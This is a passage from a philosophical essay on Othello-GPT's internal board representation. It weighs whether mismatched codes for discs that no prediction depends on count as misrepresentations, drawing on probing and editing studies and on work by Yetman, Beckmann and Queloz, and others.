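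The match with the relative board can explain this. In the endgame above, A1 is legal because B1 is "theirs" and C1 is "mine". A network that represents ownership correctly can find legal moves by checking for such patterns, regardless of how the position arose. Singh and colleagues found neurons that respond to these patterns, and editing the ownership code changes the predicted moves as the rules require. Williams grants that a model can represent one thing as a step towards predicting another.

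Yetman's *Representation in large language models* gives a general reason to prefer explanations that appeal to representations, using an example of Shea's. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes and under many conditions. If it represents its goal and its surroundings, one explanation covers all of these cases, whereas describing only the activity of its neurons would require a different explanation for each set of conditions. Similarly, a single account in terms of ownership covers many Othello positions that have little else in common.

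The reply is weaker wherever the network uses shortcuts. If a rule about recent moves is enough to find a legal square, we may be able to explain that prediction without mentioning the board. But because the edits succeeded, shortcuts probably don't explain most of the network's predictions.

### Does the reply cover every disc?

The explanation of why the network predicts A1 involves B1 and C1, but not H8 or E4. Correcting the code for E4 would raise the number of correctly encoded discs from 61 to all 62, but it wouldn't improve the prediction. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require success to depend on how closely a representation matches its target, and in this position success doesn't depend on the match at E4. So far, the reply supports only a target that includes the discs relevant to the next move.

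Yetman describes a similar case, a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one. We would still call the map wrong about the side streets, because somebody made it as a map of the whole city. Nobody made Othello-GPT's code as a map of the whole board, so the standard for calling it wrong has to come from somewhere else.

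A wrong board could count as a mistake because of the code's general role. Yetman argues that a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city, not just one trip. Likewise, the same weights track E4 in every position, and in many positions E4's owner determines whether a move is legal. This fits the evidence for circuit sharing. On this view, the function of the code for E4 is to match E4's owner, and it can fail to do so even when nothing depends on it, just as a fuel gauge can be wrong while the car is parked.

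This is a good argument for calling the E4 error a mistake, but it isn't conclusive. We could also describe the job more narrowly, as matching E4's owner only when a legal move depends on it. The error would then not be a mistake, just as a gauge designed to switch off in a parked car is not wrong when it reads zero. The probe results in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* give some support to the narrower description, but they also show that the network does not simply stop tracking squares that don't affect the next moves.

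### Can later moves make the error matter?

The argument for legal moves treats each internal state as if only the very next prediction had shaped it. Training actually adds up the losses on all the predictions in a game. Let ℓ₅₈ be the loss on the prediction after move 58, the point at which our endgame begins, and let ℓ₅₉ be the loss on the prediction after A1. If *x*₅₈ is the network's vector for move 58 at some layer, the training signal that reaches it is

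∂ℓ₅₈/∂*x*₅₈ + ∂ℓ₅₉/∂*x*₅₈.

The second term makes pre-caching possible because attention heads can still read the vector for move 58 after move 59. The owner of H8 doesn't affect the first prediction, but it determines whether White can play H2 after A1. Training can therefore reward the network for storing the owner of H8 one move before it matters, and an error about H8 might cause a wrong prediction one move later.

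The network can gain only a limited amount this way. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a head can read earlier vectors only as they stand at its own layer. If Othello-GPT works out the owner of H8 in layer 6 after move 58, only layers 7 and 8 can use the result after move 59. The earlier layers have to work from less complete information, so the network may have to compute much of the board again. The last layer's output goes only into the current prediction, so the network can't use it after later moves.

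An experimenter could test whether a wrong board causes a later error by changing the code for H8 in the vector for move 58, adding A1 to the list of moves, and checking whether the network still predicts H2. Li and colleagues would not have detected such an error, because they scored only the next prediction after each edit.

If the target is the continuation tree, the error about H8 counts as a mistake and the error about E4 does not, since E4 can't affect any remaining move. So more errors count as mistakes than with the legal-move set, but the tree still doesn't cover the whole board. Like the legal-move set, it is also a weak explanation of how the network works out which moves are legal, because it consists of legal moves.

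### What philosophers say about Othello-GPT

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that Othello-GPT maintains an internal representation of the board and relies on it to predict moves. They distinguish three levels of understanding: forming concepts, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and grasping the principles behind those facts. They place Othello-GPT at the middle level and call its understanding "dynamic" because its representation changes during the game.

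Beckmann and Queloz defend this against a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. Jet streams appear in the simulated weather, and a well-designed classifier could find them there, but the model has no variable for a jet stream, and we would not say that it understands them. The sceptic suggests that the board might be present in Othello-GPT only in this sense. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board, that its encoding reflects the board's layout, and that editing the encoding changes the predicted moves.

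To support the point about layout, Beckmann and Queloz projected the directions that the linear mine/theirs probes had learned at layer 7 onto two dimensions. Neighbouring squares lay close together, and the rows and columns formed rough lines. The researchers caution that the probing method may produce some of this pattern, because Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version even in probes trained on random projections of the moves. They also note that they did not test whether the network uses the layout.

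These replies work well against the view that the board is present only in the way jet streams are, but they help less with E4. Linear readouts can also recover the legal moves, and a network could use the layout of the squares to find legal moves without representing the owner of every disc. The edits can't show whether the network uses a disc that doesn't affect its next predictions. Accurate probes on such discs show that the information is there, but not what it is for.

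Beckmann and Queloz qualify their verdict by accepting that the network may rely on simpler rules late in the game. If it did so in our endgame, a code for E4 that didn't match the board might mean that the network had stopped tracking the disc, not that it had tracked it badly. The code might then no longer represent that disc, so it would be neither right nor wrong.

Yetman is more cautious. He gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables behaviour that relates to the feature and holds up when circumstances change slightly, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes the linear probes as evidence for the first two conditions and the edits by Nanda and colleagues as evidence for the last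 two. He concludes that Othello-GPT's states function as representations. He remains neutral on what language models represent and offers no theory of how that content is fixed.

His conditions would not settle the choice between the board and the legal moves anyway. The activations also carry information about which moves are legal, and the output weights use it to produce reliably legal predictions. Since the conditions are sufficient for representation, a network that meets them for both the board and the legal moves represents both. The conditions do exclude some candidates. For example, a printed map carries information about which ink the factory had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because drivers don't use the map for anything related to ink. The conditions can't exclude the legal moves this way, since predicting them is all that Othello-GPT does.

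In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT to illustrate what probes can show. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several kinds of theories of representation, including structural theories and "teleosemantic" ones, which base content on function. They conclude that the models have robust internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. So even if the wrong code for E4 is a misrepresentation, it need not be a false belief.

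### Giving different parts of the network different targets

We could say that the board is the target in the middle layers and the legal-move set is the target near the output. The error about H8 would then be a mistake in an intermediate step that doesn't affect the answer. Similarly, a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then multiplies by zero has made a mistake but still gets the right result.

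This proposal fits the evidence that many neurons in the middle layers respond to ownership, while the output weights pick out playable squares. However, the two kinds of information are not confined to separate layers. The network's top prediction is usually legal after the first layer, and a probe can still recover nearly the whole board after the last. It would be more accurate to assign targets to directions in the activations than to layers. The direction that encodes who owns H8 would have H8's owner as its target, and the directions that the output weights read would have the legal moves as theirs.

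The harder problem is that this proposal makes a direction's target depend on what the neurons that read it need. In our endgame, no prediction needs the owner of E4, so we can call the E4 error a mistake only if we judge the code by its role across all positions, which is the same disputed step as before. The proposal does answer the argument from training, though, because it allows an intermediate step to have a different purpose from the output.

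### Limiting the target to the squares that matter

Alternatively, the target could be the relative board, but only on squares that affect the next legal moves. Only the error about B1 would then count as a mistake, not those about H8 and E4. This explanation still relies on ownership, and it fits the fact that probes are less accurate on squares that don't affect the next moves.

It is hard to say which squares matter. Suppose that in a different position A1 is legal along both its row and its column. B1 and A2 are "theirs", while C1, A3 and B2 are "mine". If the network gets only B1 or only A2 wrong, A1 is still legal along the other line. If it gets both wrong, A1 looks illegal.

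Yetman discusses the same problem for causes in general. If a grease fire and a lightning strike would each have been enough to burn down a house, removing either one makes no difference, although both played a part. If a square matters only when an error there alone would change the legal moves, neither B1 nor A2 matters to the legality of A1, and the target may leave out both discs that make A1 legal. If a square matters whenever it belongs to some set of squares that would be enough to make a move legal, both matter. But then the target includes discs that the network can get wrong without changing the legal moves, which is what this proposal was supposed to avoid.

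The target would also change with every move, and working out which discs it includes would require knowing the board. This is manageable, since whoever states the target can look at the true board even if the network can't. A more serious problem is that the network's accurate codes for discs outside the target would represent nothing and would just be by-products of weights that are useful elsewhere. Circuit sharing makes that possible, but it means treating the same code, read by the same weights, as a representation at one move and not at the next.

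### Leaving the question unsettled

The last option is to accept that nothing determines whether the mismatch at E4 is a mistake. Without deciding this, we can still explain why the network predicts A1 by citing its codes for A1, B1 and C1, and why it encodes E4 at all by citing the weights it uses in other positions. We can also predict what would happen if we edited H8.

Yetman's reason for dropping misrepresentation from his conditions somewhat supports this option. He points out that a driver could hold an accurate map the wrong way round and reliably get lost, so a representation explains success or failure only together with how the system uses it. If we know how the model encodes E4, who really owns the disc there and what the later layers do with that code, calling the code a mistake seems to explain nothing more.

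This view leaves us without a standard of correctness for these discs, and many philosophers think that representation requires one. Beckmann and Queloz describe a way to supply it. If training gives a state the function of representing one thing, it is an error when the state activates in response to something else. They cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training does give functions to a model's internal states, because it selects them for their effects.

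That works only if the training history supports only one function. For Shea's frog it does, since the habit survived because the prey was food. With E4, the history seems to fit two descriptions equally well. Whenever tracking E4's owner reduced the loss, the owner affected the current prediction or a later one. So "match E4's owner" and "match E4's owner when a prediction depends on it" describe the same past successes, and differ only in cases that had no effect on training.

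This indeterminacy arises only for discs that cannot affect any prediction their code might influence. An error about B1 is still a mistake, and so is an error about H8 if the network uses the stored code after the next move. If somebody fine-tuned the network to output which player had more discs, a wrong code for E4 could also make its answer wrong. But the fine-tuning would have given the code a new function, so we couldn't infer from that error whether the code was wrong before.
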